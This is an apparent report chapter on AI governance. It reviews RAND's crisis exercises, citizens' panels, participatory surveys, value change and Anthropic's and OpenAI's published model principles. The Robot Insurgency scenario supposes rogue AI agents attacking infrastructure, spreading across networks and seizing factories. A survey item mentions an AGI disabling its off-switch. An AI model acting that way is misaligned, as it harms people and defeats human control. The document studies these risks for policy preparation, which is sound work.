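Scanning is only useful if somebody acts on the results, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) reviews earlier research on foresight, which includes scanning and scenarios. One study found that foresight exercises had a significant influence on research priorities in several European countries but little on regulation or the design of institutions. Another found that innovation policy was more effective in OECD countries that used foresight, especially where it was part of the normal planning process, though this correlation may exist because well-run governments are better at both foresight and innovation policy. A third found that few exercises linked their insights to specific policy measures.

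Research budgets are easier to change than laws, which might explain the first result. A funding agency can move money towards a promising subject within its yearly cycle, and few people will object. A regulator usually needs new legal powers and has to persuade the companies that would bear the cost.

Azin and Zandhessami also describe a mismatch between foresight, which looks far ahead, and policy, which follows short cycles. The OECD survey asked what governments could achieve over 10 to 20 years, much longer than most ministers stay in office. Foresight can also be too slow to keep up with AI. About 30 months passed between the start of the survey and the publication of the trajectories, long enough for an indicator that doubles every seven months to grow about twentyfold.

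Organisations also tend to keep foresight apart from the people who carry out policy. The Dutch Signal Group at least reports each year to the Delta commissioner, whereas the Safety Report goes to governments in general and leaves the choice of response to them. That independence probably helps countries with very different policies to support the same document, but it also lets each of them receive a warning without having to respond. A government could reduce this problem while keeping the report independent by requiring one of its own ministers to reply publicly to each edition and update within a fixed time.

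## RAND's crisis exercises about artificial general intelligence

In a crisis exercise, a group of officials receives a warning and has a few hours to decide together how to respond. RAND, the institute where robust decision making began, runs a series of "Day After" exercises about AI, most of which simulate a meeting of senior American officials in a sudden emergency. RAND's researchers on the project think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, and want to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

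### How an exercise works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. Players represent the interests of the office they are given, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. They need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

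The organisers set each scenario 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. Each scenario has to present an acute crisis that also shows where AI is heading. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on what is known, and they discuss aims and options. In the second, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players reconsider their earlier advice. Some groups then work backwards to ask what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs. They look for the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they lacked.

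The method is older than the current interest in AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, analysts used it to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems.

An official can test a policy at her desk against a written scenario, such as one of the British government's five, but she works alone with the information its writers chose to include. Players in a meeting ask for things the writers may not have thought of. When Smith and colleagues' players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure, they realised they did not know which systems those were, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. A meeting also shows where colleagues disagree and how much time they lose over it. The second turn then tests whether their first decision has left them able to cope with what happens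 next.

By October 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. Girven, who works on the project, estimates that these runs took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the "hundreds".

### Decisions that depended on missing facts

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

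In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they would have treated the attack as an act of war and moved to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought rapid cooperation with China was essential to lock down networks before the agents spread. A government can hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn would leave it badly placed for the second turn.

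Players therefore wanted the government to invest in quickly identifying who is behind an AI attack. The value of this investment depends on how unsure officials are to begin with. In an example with invented numbers, officials must either confront China or cooperate with it, and the damage is 10 if their choice suits the real culprit and 100 if it does not. If they think both explanations are equally likely, the expected damage is 55 whichever they choose. A team of investigators who are right 80% of the time would cut that to 28. The same team would not help officials who are already 90% sure of the culprit, because a contrary finding would still leave them 69% sure and they would act as before. Investigators would have to be right more than 90% of the time to change those officials' decision.

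Players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning measures worth taking whoever the attacker was. These were stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Some of these don't fit the label. Drawing up a plan takes little effort, but disconnecting a healthy data centre hurts everyone who relies on it. The players recognised this and asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their emergency measures would do.

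They also found that the government lacked practical means to respond. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, and thought this would require the cooperation of manufacturers, many of them abroad. The groups also wanted a channel to Beijing set up in advance, a way to fight back against the agents, and backups for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to organise any of this. The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous devices, while others feared they would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

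In the Two Moonshots scenario, which involves no attack, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has already done so and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players in the six runs often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American developers. Players also saw chances to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

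The players disagreed about what reaching AGI first would bring. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about the dangers of the technology would have given up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

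Better information could narrow the dispute over the advantage of being first, but it would do less to resolve the dispute over how much risk to humanity is acceptable to stay ahead of a rival. Both camps still needed to know whether the claims were true, but the government in the exercise had no quick way to check China's timetable or the company's announcement.

In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants and reported the results in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026). Participants disagreed about whether AI merely helps people make biological weapons or changes the threat altogether. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue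 the people likely to misuse them, what should justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This choice is easier to defend than most because it doesn't depend on their other arguments. Detecting an unusual outbreak early is useful whether the virus came from a laboratory, a terrorist or nature, and whether or not AI helped create it.

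### Players in Europe and outside government

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, using a scenario based on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals launch large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government funded and publicly backed. In the second, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

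The officials had no preset threshold for a national emergency, so they spent time debating whether the attacks qualified when they could have been responding. They also knew that acting against FlowGPT's developer would mean admitting a failure and damaging a company the state had chosen to support. They had only the developer's account of the model's risks, and no baseline review of which public systems were most exposed. They disagreed on whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

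To address these problems, they asked for escalation thresholds, reviews of cyberdefences, independent experts to evaluate AI models, and international arrangements that can start work quickly. They thought specific advice to the people most at risk would help more than general warnings. They suggested that public funding and government contracts could give the state leverage to obtain more information from developers. The escalation thresholds are the kind of trigger used in adaptive plans, and a cabinet could agree on them outside a crisis with little effort.

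Another group of exercises dealt with economic disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work too fast for existing safety nets to cope. British participants who discussed the government's 2023 scenarios had also thought job losses were inevitable. Todd's review of forecasts has found no large effect on employment so far, so the players' warning is about how much job loss safety nets could handle and gives little indication of when it will happen.

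RAND also asked what people outside government could do. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, draw on five exercises, interviews and earlier research. They suggest that large developers set up separate risk teams with a formal route for raising alarms. They also suggest that smaller firms at least list their uses of AI, put a named executive in charge and let people override the system where the consequences are serious. Insurers, investors and large customers could reward safer developers. Employers, unions and charities could plan for retraining and help communities withstand shocks.

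Different players reached different conclusions. The American security groups thought a great deal about China, the European officials about a company their own state had promoted, and the economic groups about unemployment. But RAND changed the scenario along with the players, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the players. Running Two Moonshots with a German cabinet, or Robot Insurgency with American union leaders, would help separate the effects of the players from those of the scenario.

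### How much the exercises can prove

Of the 50 places on the simulated "Principals Committee" across the four Robot Insurgency runs, current or former government principals filled only seven. Government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. Eleven of the 12 players in the third run were analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth run consisted entirely of people who had worked in government. Using analysts does little harm when the aim is to find ideas, but it makes the results a poor guide to what an actual committee would decide.

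RAND mainly invited people whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, others who had shown an interest, and people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND experts. An official who considers AGI a distraction is less likely to be invited or to spend an afternoon on an exercise about it.

Some of the findings also follow from how the organisers designed the scenarios. RAND did not tell players in the first turn of Robot Insurgency who had attacked them, and they wanted a better way to find out. The FlowGPT exercise gave officials no trustworthy way to assess the model, and they asked for one. Results that the script did not dictate deserve more weight. One example is the time European officials lost deciding whether they faced a crisis, which is evidence of their behaviour rather than their opinions.

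In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) suspects that such scenarios often serve the people who write them. He mainly criticises AI companies, which run their own "day after" exercises, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October. Lawson describes executives who expect a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within six to 12 months and are hurrying to brief Congress about it. He thinks the press then treats the scenario as evidence of the threat. He cites a RAND exercise published in 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In this year's actual war with Iran, he writes, cyberattacks have been Iran's least effective response.

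An exercise isn't a forecast, and its players may learn something even if the scenario never happens. Lawson accepts that contingency planning matters and that political scientists have made wargaming more systematic. But his criticism applies to anyone who cites the number of exercises as a reason to expect an AI attack. RAND is a non-profit and sells no AI models, although some donors who supported its Robot Insurgency work also fund research on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

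Another weakness is that players did not have to work within a budget. RAND looked for the capabilities they wished they had, and they produced long lists without having to choose between, for example, a new surveillance network and a backup for the power grid. They also made no real sacrifices and faced no objections from factory owners, which made it easier to recommend shutting down a country's robots.

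RAND's exercises have no control group, but Smith and colleagues want to rerun Robot Insurgency with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as rapid attribution, which would provide something close to one. If RAND randomly assigned players to a version with or without rapid attribution, it could measure whether the capability changes their decisions. It still could not show that those decisions would end the crisis sooner, because the scenario's writers decide what happens next.

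The gaps that players found are better evidence than the remedies they proposed, because others can check the gaps outside the exercise. For example, a single run can show that players cannot say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, and a lawyer can then look up whether anyone does.

### Preparations that recur

The table compares the preparations players wanted in the four security scenarios. A dash means the main findings for that scenario contain nothing similar.

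| Preparation | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift | FlowGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ability to assess AI | Checks on claims of AGI | Rapid analysis of AI agents | Monitoring of proliferation | Independent evaluation of models |
| Links with developers and manufacturers | Framework for working together | Coordinated shutdowns | – | Regular flow of information |
| Early detection and protection | – | Backups and secure communications | Biological surveillance | Reviews of cyberdefences |
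| Plans agreed beforehand | – | Response and shutdown plans | Playbooks for the new capabilities | Escalation thresholds |
| International channels | Disputed | Back channel to China | – | Frameworks that start quickly |

Only the ability to assess AI appears in all four columns, though in Viral Uplift this means, more loosely, watching who is acquiring dangerous capabilities. RAND helped design all four scenarios and recorded the results in much the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent exercises would be. But METR's difficulties with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and with Anthropic's redactions also suggest that this ability is needed. A government that had to judge either company's systems quickly would be in much the same position as the officials facing FlowGPT.

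The case for links with companies is nearly as broad, though players wanted them for different purposes. In Two Moonshots the government mostly looked for ways to help a developer, while the Europeans needed information from one they might have to restrain. An agreement designed for the first purpose could make the second harder, since a state that has invested money and prestige in a company has more to lose by acting against it. The European officials were in that position at the start of their first turn.

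## Who takes part: a citizens' panel, a participatory study and a global survey

The players in RAND's security exercises were mostly officials and analysts, but the shutdowns and emergency powers they discussed would have affected everyone else. Under deep uncertainty, there are three reasons to involve more of the people a policy will affect.

One reason to consult outsiders is that they know things experts miss. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard AI tests measure a system's immediate output and reveal little about how people use it or act on its answers. It argues that consulting outsiders can uncover harms before a system's release, and unexpected uses and slow declines in performance afterwards. For example, a nurse may know that her colleagues have stopped checking an AI's dosage suggestions, which no benchmark would show.

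People also disagree about what counts as a good outcome, and technical expertise doesn't settle that. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) observe in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that groups can agree on a principle such as privacy and still differ over how much of it to give up for life-saving medical research. Governments therefore need to balance these views in ways that all sides accept as legitimate.

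Finally, an adaptive plan needs consent for longer than an ordinary law does, because it will change after people have accepted it. A developer that agreed to a reporting duty may need a licence two years later. It will probably resist the change less if it helped decide what would trigger it, though this is not well established.

### Belgium's citizens' panel

Between February and April 2024, 60 randomly selected Belgians spent three weekends in Brussels discussing how AI should develop in Europe. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union at the time. According to *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024), no presidency had organised a citizens' assembly before.

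The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how the organisers recruited a citizens' panel. They wrote to 16,200 people, and 1,170, about 7%, offered to take part. From these they chose 60 who roughly matched the population in region, language, sex and education, with extra places for young people. They paid each participant €320, arranged childcare and offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away. Only three people dropped out. Even so, people with little schooling were harder to recruit. Ten participants had gone no further than lower secondary school, against a target of about 13.

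On the first weekend, the citizens tried out 15 uses of AI, and experts answered questions the citizens had written. On the second, they heard about the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and discussed in small groups which effects of AI they would welcome in areas such as work, health and defence. On the third, experts commented on the draft messages, and the citizens voted on each one. The organisers asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations, partly because technical advice would soon be out of date.

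The panel approved nine messages almost unanimously. It wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and everyone in Europe to have a right of access to AI. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, reports that the citizens also wanted a human involved in every decision and a higher risk level for deepfakes than the AI Act gives them. Press Club Brussels singled out deepfakes and AI's environmental impact as concerns that EU policy did not address enough.

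Other panels have reached similar conclusions. Davies saw many of the same themes in a British "People's Panel on AI" held in November 2023. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a later assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 randomly selected people made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control. This makes it less likely that the Belgian panel called for human control only because of who happened to attend.

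The citizens presented their work on 25 May 2024. The prime minister said the results "can feed into" EU policies, according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. He also promised to take the message into account and invited the citizens to his office. Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, said some of their ideas were already in the AI Act and others, such as those on education, were new. The ministry's accounts do not mention any law, budget or negotiating position that changed.

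The request about deepfakes came too late to affect the AI Act, because the EU institutions had agreed on it in December 2023, more than two months before the panel's first weekend. The panel was meant to inform the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, but the agenda was adopted about a month after the presentation, which left little time for changes.

### Pairing harms with people who should act

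Whereas a citizens' panel produces a text that a group can agree on, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) collected individual proposals, each naming who should act and what they should do. The study covered ten harms that generative AI might cause through the news media, including misinformation, unemployment and addiction.

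In the first survey, 40 Americans each read three short stories written by GPT-4 and set five years in the future. Each story illustrated one harm, and participants suggested four pairs of actor and action for each story. The researchers merged duplicates and removed suggestions that no policy could carry out, which left 228 pairs involving 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. In the second survey, 86 other people rated how strongly they agreed with these proposals and how urgent they considered them.

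The second survey changed the results considerably. Government was the actor in 27% of the 228 pairs but in only 10% of those that ranked among the top five for any harm. The share for news publishers rose from 21% to 36%, and for schools from 9% to 18%. Fact-checking was the highest priority, while bans and strict limits on AI mostly ranked near the bottom. Only one person had suggested that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms on them, so a simple count of suggestions would have ranked this idea low, but the raters gave it an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7.

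The ratings also show where people disagree. The statement that employers should not replace human jobs with AI had an average agreement of 5.08, but the answers varied far more than usual. A ministry could expect a dispute over such a rule despite the seemingly favorable average.

Participants readily approved of the proposals. Average agreement was 5.65, and the raters called nearly half of the proposals high priority. They were not a representative sample and, like RAND's players, had no budget to keep to. Barnett and colleagues warn that some popular-sounding ideas could be dangerous, such as letting governments punish false information, which might lead to mass censorship.

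The researchers then had a language model turn the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. A policy expert on the team checked the sheets, but the researchers did not test them with policymakers.

### Fifty-five leaders and a global survey

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked who should govern AGI and how. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes three phases of the study. In the first, 55 AI leaders gave their views on 22 questions. In the second, 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible rules. The third produced five scenarios that run to 2035.

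These headline numbers need qualification. The Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023) says the team interviewed about 25 of the leaders and "documented" another 30. According to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people signed in to the survey, but only 229 answered at least one question. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. The team recruited participants through its own network, so the results do not represent the world's population or its AI experts.

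The survey used a Real-Time Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer a series of questionnaires, each based on the results of the last. A Real-Time Delphi uses a single questionnaire, and this one stayed open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants could return as often as they liked, read other people's comments and revise their own.

They rated each rule from 0 to 10, and the report gives the share who chose 9 or 10. The highest share, 75%, was for a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. A rule that an AGI must always identify itself as AI got 74%, while a rule that every AGI must have built-in software for continuous auditing got only 29%. Some highly rated rules resemble parts of an adaptive plan, including a search for early signs of superintelligence (59%).

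Opinion was much more divided on who should enforce the rules. The survey offered five models of global governance, and between 41% and 51% of respondents thought each would be effective. A UN agency working with other international bodies got 47%, and a decentralised system that nobody owns got 45%. If all 229 people answered both questions, the difference is about five people. Whittlestone and Clarke describe this pattern, in which people agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

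The report also prints objections next to the scores, which makes it more useful than the percentages alone. One participant liked requiring users to keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, because it would help explain failures. Another thought it would invite privacy violations. A government drafting such a rule would learn from these comments that it must decide who may read the log.

The Millennium Project (2026) announced the final report, with its scenarios, in August 2026. The project says that its study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, to ask Jerome Glenn, the project's head, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel included Yoshua Bengio of the International AI Safety Report. The study therefore seems to have helped put AGI on the agenda of people close to the UN, but the Council cannot make rules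 for governments.

### A framework with interpreters

None of these designs specifies how officials should turn what they hear into a decision. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes a procedure for doing this when a government is deciding how to respond to a particular AI system. Officials consider how the system would expand or restrict what people can do. Fourie intends the procedure to complement risk assessments.

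Five groups take part: policymakers, people affected by the system, independent experts, the system's developers, and interpreters. The independent experts cannot work for the developer. The interpreters explain technical points to the other participants and help affected people express their views. At the end, they check whether the discussion represented those views fairly.

Suppose an education ministry is considering an AI tutor for all its schools. Officials and representatives of the other groups first meet in what Fourie calls the coordinative space. They set the scope, the deadline, the standards of evidence and the rule for making a decision when people cannot agree, and they choose the participants and facilitators. The widest group then meets in the communicative space. Parents, teachers, pupils and developers agree on what terms such as "opportunity" mean in this case and judge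 whether the tutor would expand opportunity, restrict it or do both. Facilitators keep a log of the arguments instead of a numerical score.

In the decision space, the facilitators first check that everyone followed the rules. The decision makers then apply the rule they set at the start and publish their decision, the reasons for it and the remaining disagreements. They might fund a trial, set a technical standard or ban the tutor for young children.

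Fourie expects the process to take a lot of time, though not a prohibitive amount. He does not report a trial, so it is unclear whether officials would follow the procedure or participants would find it fair.

### Whether lay people know enough

Some participants lacked information. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, observed the Belgian panel and an earlier European one on virtual worlds. In the final session of the European panel, someone was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. The Belgian organisers gave no introductory briefing and chose not to explain how AI works, reasoning that the citizens' expertise was social and human. Some of the citizens felt they knew too little to say much about the economy.

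But experts can produce unworkable ideas too. In the Millennium Project's survey, 60% of respondents gave a 9 or 10 to making AGI obey Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction stories that are often about how the laws go wrong. Lay participants raised points that specialists had neglected. Barnett and colleagues note that their respondents gave responsibilities to schools and unions, which AI regulation normally overlooks.

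The objection is strongest when the question is technical. A citizens' panel is poorly placed to estimate how fast METR's time horizon will double, but it can say how much harm would justify a licensing law. Officials can combine the experts' estimate with the panel's judgement to set the law's trigger. The panel would still need a proper briefing on the possible harms.

### Industry influence and consultation for show

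Petit and Oleart call the Belgian panel "citizenwashing", meaning that it gave an appearance of public support to policies that large technology companies had already shaped. They note that most of its 40-plus experts came from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. The reading list included a book by Microsoft's president. The panel's own report lists a Microsoft employee on the committee that oversaw the process and two more among the speakers and advisers.

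Their most serious evidence concerns the last weekend. The organisers felt that participants had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the choice of speakers to "re-balance" this. During the panel, the average score for trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and the score for seeing AI as a threat to jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers present these shifts as proof that panels transform people's attitudes, but without a comparison group that heard different speakers, nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from the selection of speakers.

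The citizens did more than repeat the industry's views. Petit and Oleart describe the economic proposals as dominated by private investment and low taxes, but the panel's text also suggests a robot tax and warns that AI monopolies could endanger democracy. Petit and Oleart attended all the joint sessions but could follow only the French-speaking working groups.

Random selection keeps lobbyists from taking the participants' seats, but the organisers still decide who speaks to the panel. They could publish every speaker's financial interests and let the citizens choose some of the speakers. Fourie's framework would bring organised groups back in, which Petit and Oleart would welcome for unions and charities. But the framework also lets affected people nominate themselves and gives developers a place in the opening and closing stages. A company with a policy department will be able to attend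 more easily than a warehouse worker will, so a government using the framework should fill some of the places by lot.

Funders can also influence a project's agenda even when no company takes part. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) says that the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the first phase of its study. This is useful to know when considering the study's choice of questions, though it does not make the findings wrong.

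Panels on other subjects show that consultation can be more than symbolic. Petit and Oleart cite British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform as one of the rare attempts to link a panel to a binding decision. The provincial government promised in advance to put the assembly's proposal to a referendum, and in 2005 about 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required. In Ireland, citizens' deliberations preceded the referendums that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and opened the way to legal abortion in 2018.

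These panels answered questions that voters could settle with a yes or no. The Belgian citizens had to produce a vision, which a minister can praise without acting on it. If the government had asked them how many serious AI incidents should bring a licensing law into force, it would have had to accept or reject their answer.

### Deliberating while AI advances

The Belgian panel took three months from its first session to the presentation of its results. A government that waited for a trigger before calling such a panel would have to set the trigger lower to allow for this delay. In the earlier example with quarterly reviews, the trigger would fall from about 111 hours to about 62 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

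A panel that meets before the trigger adds no delay, because its members can decide in advance what they want the government to do if a given kind of harm appears. Meeting early is also a good reason to ask citizens about values instead of particular models. The Belgian panel's call for human involvement in decisions is still relevant in December 2026, but its advice on the chatbots of early 2024 would be out of date.

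Smaller exercises can be much faster. Half of Barnett and colleagues' participants finished the first survey within 17 minutes and the second within 12, and the researchers paid them about $460 altogether. A government could repeat such a survey every quarter and hold a full panel only when the answers change. However, people answering a survey would not hear why others disagree, as they would in a panel discussion.

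AI may also reduce the work of running a panel. The Belgian organisers tested software that transcribed and summarised some of the discussions. They found the summaries largely consistent with the facilitators' notes when each speaker had a microphone, but recordings from a laptop on the table were unreliable. Petit and Oleart call the transcription test unsuccessful. The software would save time only on reporting, a small part of the three months.

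### Did taking part change a decision?

| Design | Who took part | What they produced | Known effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian citizens' panel | 60 people chosen by lot | Nine messages | Official promises, but no named change of policy |
| Harms-and-actions study | 40 people, then 86 others | 228 ranked proposals | None reported |
| Millennium Project | 55 leaders, then 229 survey respondents | 41 rated rules and five governance models | By its own account, led to an expert panel for former UN Assembly presidents |
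| Deliberative framework | Five groups proposed | A published decision with reasons | No trial reported |

The Millennium Project has the strongest case for having had influence, because it had a network of prominent people and a chairman who could take the results to the UN. However, its participants were the least like the general public. The Belgian panel was more like the general public and a government hosted it, but it met after the main law had been settled. Barnett and colleagues set out to develop a method, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of a policy change as a failure.

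Influence is also hard to detect. If a panel recommends what a government already intended to do, the citizens may have been steered, or they may have agreed. A government could show how its decision changed by depositing a provisional version with an independent auditor before the panel meets. This version would stay sealed until the panel finished, so that it couldn't influence the citizens. The government would then publish it with the final decision and explain each change and each recommendation it refused.

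## Re-examining values: explainability, a public vote and OpenAI's Model Spec

A citizens' panel can tell a government what its members value when they meet, but an adaptive plan may run for years, and values may change in that time. Values therefore belong among the uncertainties, alongside how a system works and how likely its possible futures are. A plan can be right about every fact and still deliver something people no longer want. Engineers designed today's energy systems before sustainability was a major value, as van de Poel notes in *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), and countries now have to rebuild them.

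### How a technology can produce a new value

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, and his colleague Olya Kudina developed an account of such changes. Following the American pragmatist John Dewey, they treat values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. A new technology can put people in a situation that feels wrong before they can say why. People first apply their existing values to it. If those do not settle what to do, they inquire further and may reinterpret an old value or form a new one.

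Van de Poel's example from AI is explainability, which people came to value because machine learning is opaque. Suppose a bank uses machine learning to decide on loans and turns down a shopkeeper with a good record. She feels that something is wrong, even though the bank kept her data private and its system treats men and women alike and is more accurate than the clerk it replaced. Privacy, accuracy and fairness do not settle what the bank owes her. When she asks why she was refused, she learns that nobody can tell her, including the people who built the system.

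If a manager at the bank looks at her case again, that may resolve it. But if the same complaint comes up in hospitals, courts and welfare offices, people start to expect reasons from any system that makes decisions about them. Explainability has become a value once they bring that expectation to the next system before anything has gone wrong.

Van de Poel calls explainability only a "(somewhat) new value", which seems right, since judges and officials had to give reasons long before computers. Cheon's *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* describes its moral status, its purpose and who should receive the explanations as unresolved. Cheon proposes a duty to explain that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it, and gives it two purposes: to give people affected by a decision good grounds to trust it, and to protect the autonomy of the people who make decisions. An explanation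 that serves one purpose may not serve the other. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that explainability requirements may demonstrate control on paper without helping anyone judge better.

### New values, new meanings and new rankings

Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) distinguish several kinds of value change in *Value Change and Technological Design*. Three matter most for policy because each affects a comparison of options differently.

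| Change | Example from other technologies | Possible example for explainability | Effect on a comparison of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value | Sustainability in energy | Regulators begin to ask whether a system can give reasons | Adds an objective |
| New meaning | Privacy, once mostly about physical space, now mostly about data | An explanation must be one that a claimant can contest, and a log for engineers no longer counts | Changes the scores |
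| New ranking | Car designers give more weight to the safety of cyclists and pedestrians | Reasons come to matter more relative to accuracy | Changes the weights |

An old value can also become relevant to a technology. People valued health long before wind turbines existed, but designers had no reason to connect the two until studies linked turbine noise to health problems among people living nearby.

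Researchers disagree about how quickly values change. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) reviews the main theories. Geert Hofstede held that a culture's values usually take 50 to 100 years to change. Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as generations replace one another. Other studies have found quicker shifts after terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the coronavirus pandemic. In Shalom Schwartz's theory, everyone shares ten basic values and only their ranking can change, which would make explainability a new use of an older value.

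A ministry doesn't have to settle this dispute, because AI policy depends on what people expect of AI. People can revise their expectations of a particular technology within a few years, even if their basic values hardly change.

### A public vote on a model's principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, let members of the public vote on principles for a language model. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff had compiled that list themselves.

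About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of the adult population, used an online platform called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave. They could also add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting patterns and favours statements that do well in every group. Roughly speaking, it ranks statements by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group has 80% of the voters and the other has 20%. A statement supported by 98% of the large group and 30% of the small one has 84% support overall, but its product is only 0.29. A statement supported by 80% of each group has 80% support overall, but its product is 0.64, so it ranks higher. This protects minorities from being outvoted. It also keeps the most disputed statements, such as one that put individual liberty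 above collective welfare, off the final list.

The researchers rewrote the most widely supported statements as a list of principles. About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. The researchers trained one small model on each list. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic published these results that October in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

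In March 2024 Anthropic took a principle about respect for disability rights from the vote and added it to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models. The two organisations do not appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution it adopted in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. A single vote cannot detect changes in values, so somebody would have to put the same statements to a new sample every year or two and see which had gained or lost support.

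### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has revised its written values much more often. Its Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, published in 2024, contained objectives, rules and default behaviours. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults, which included expressing uncertainty, encouraging kindness and not trying to change anyone's mind.

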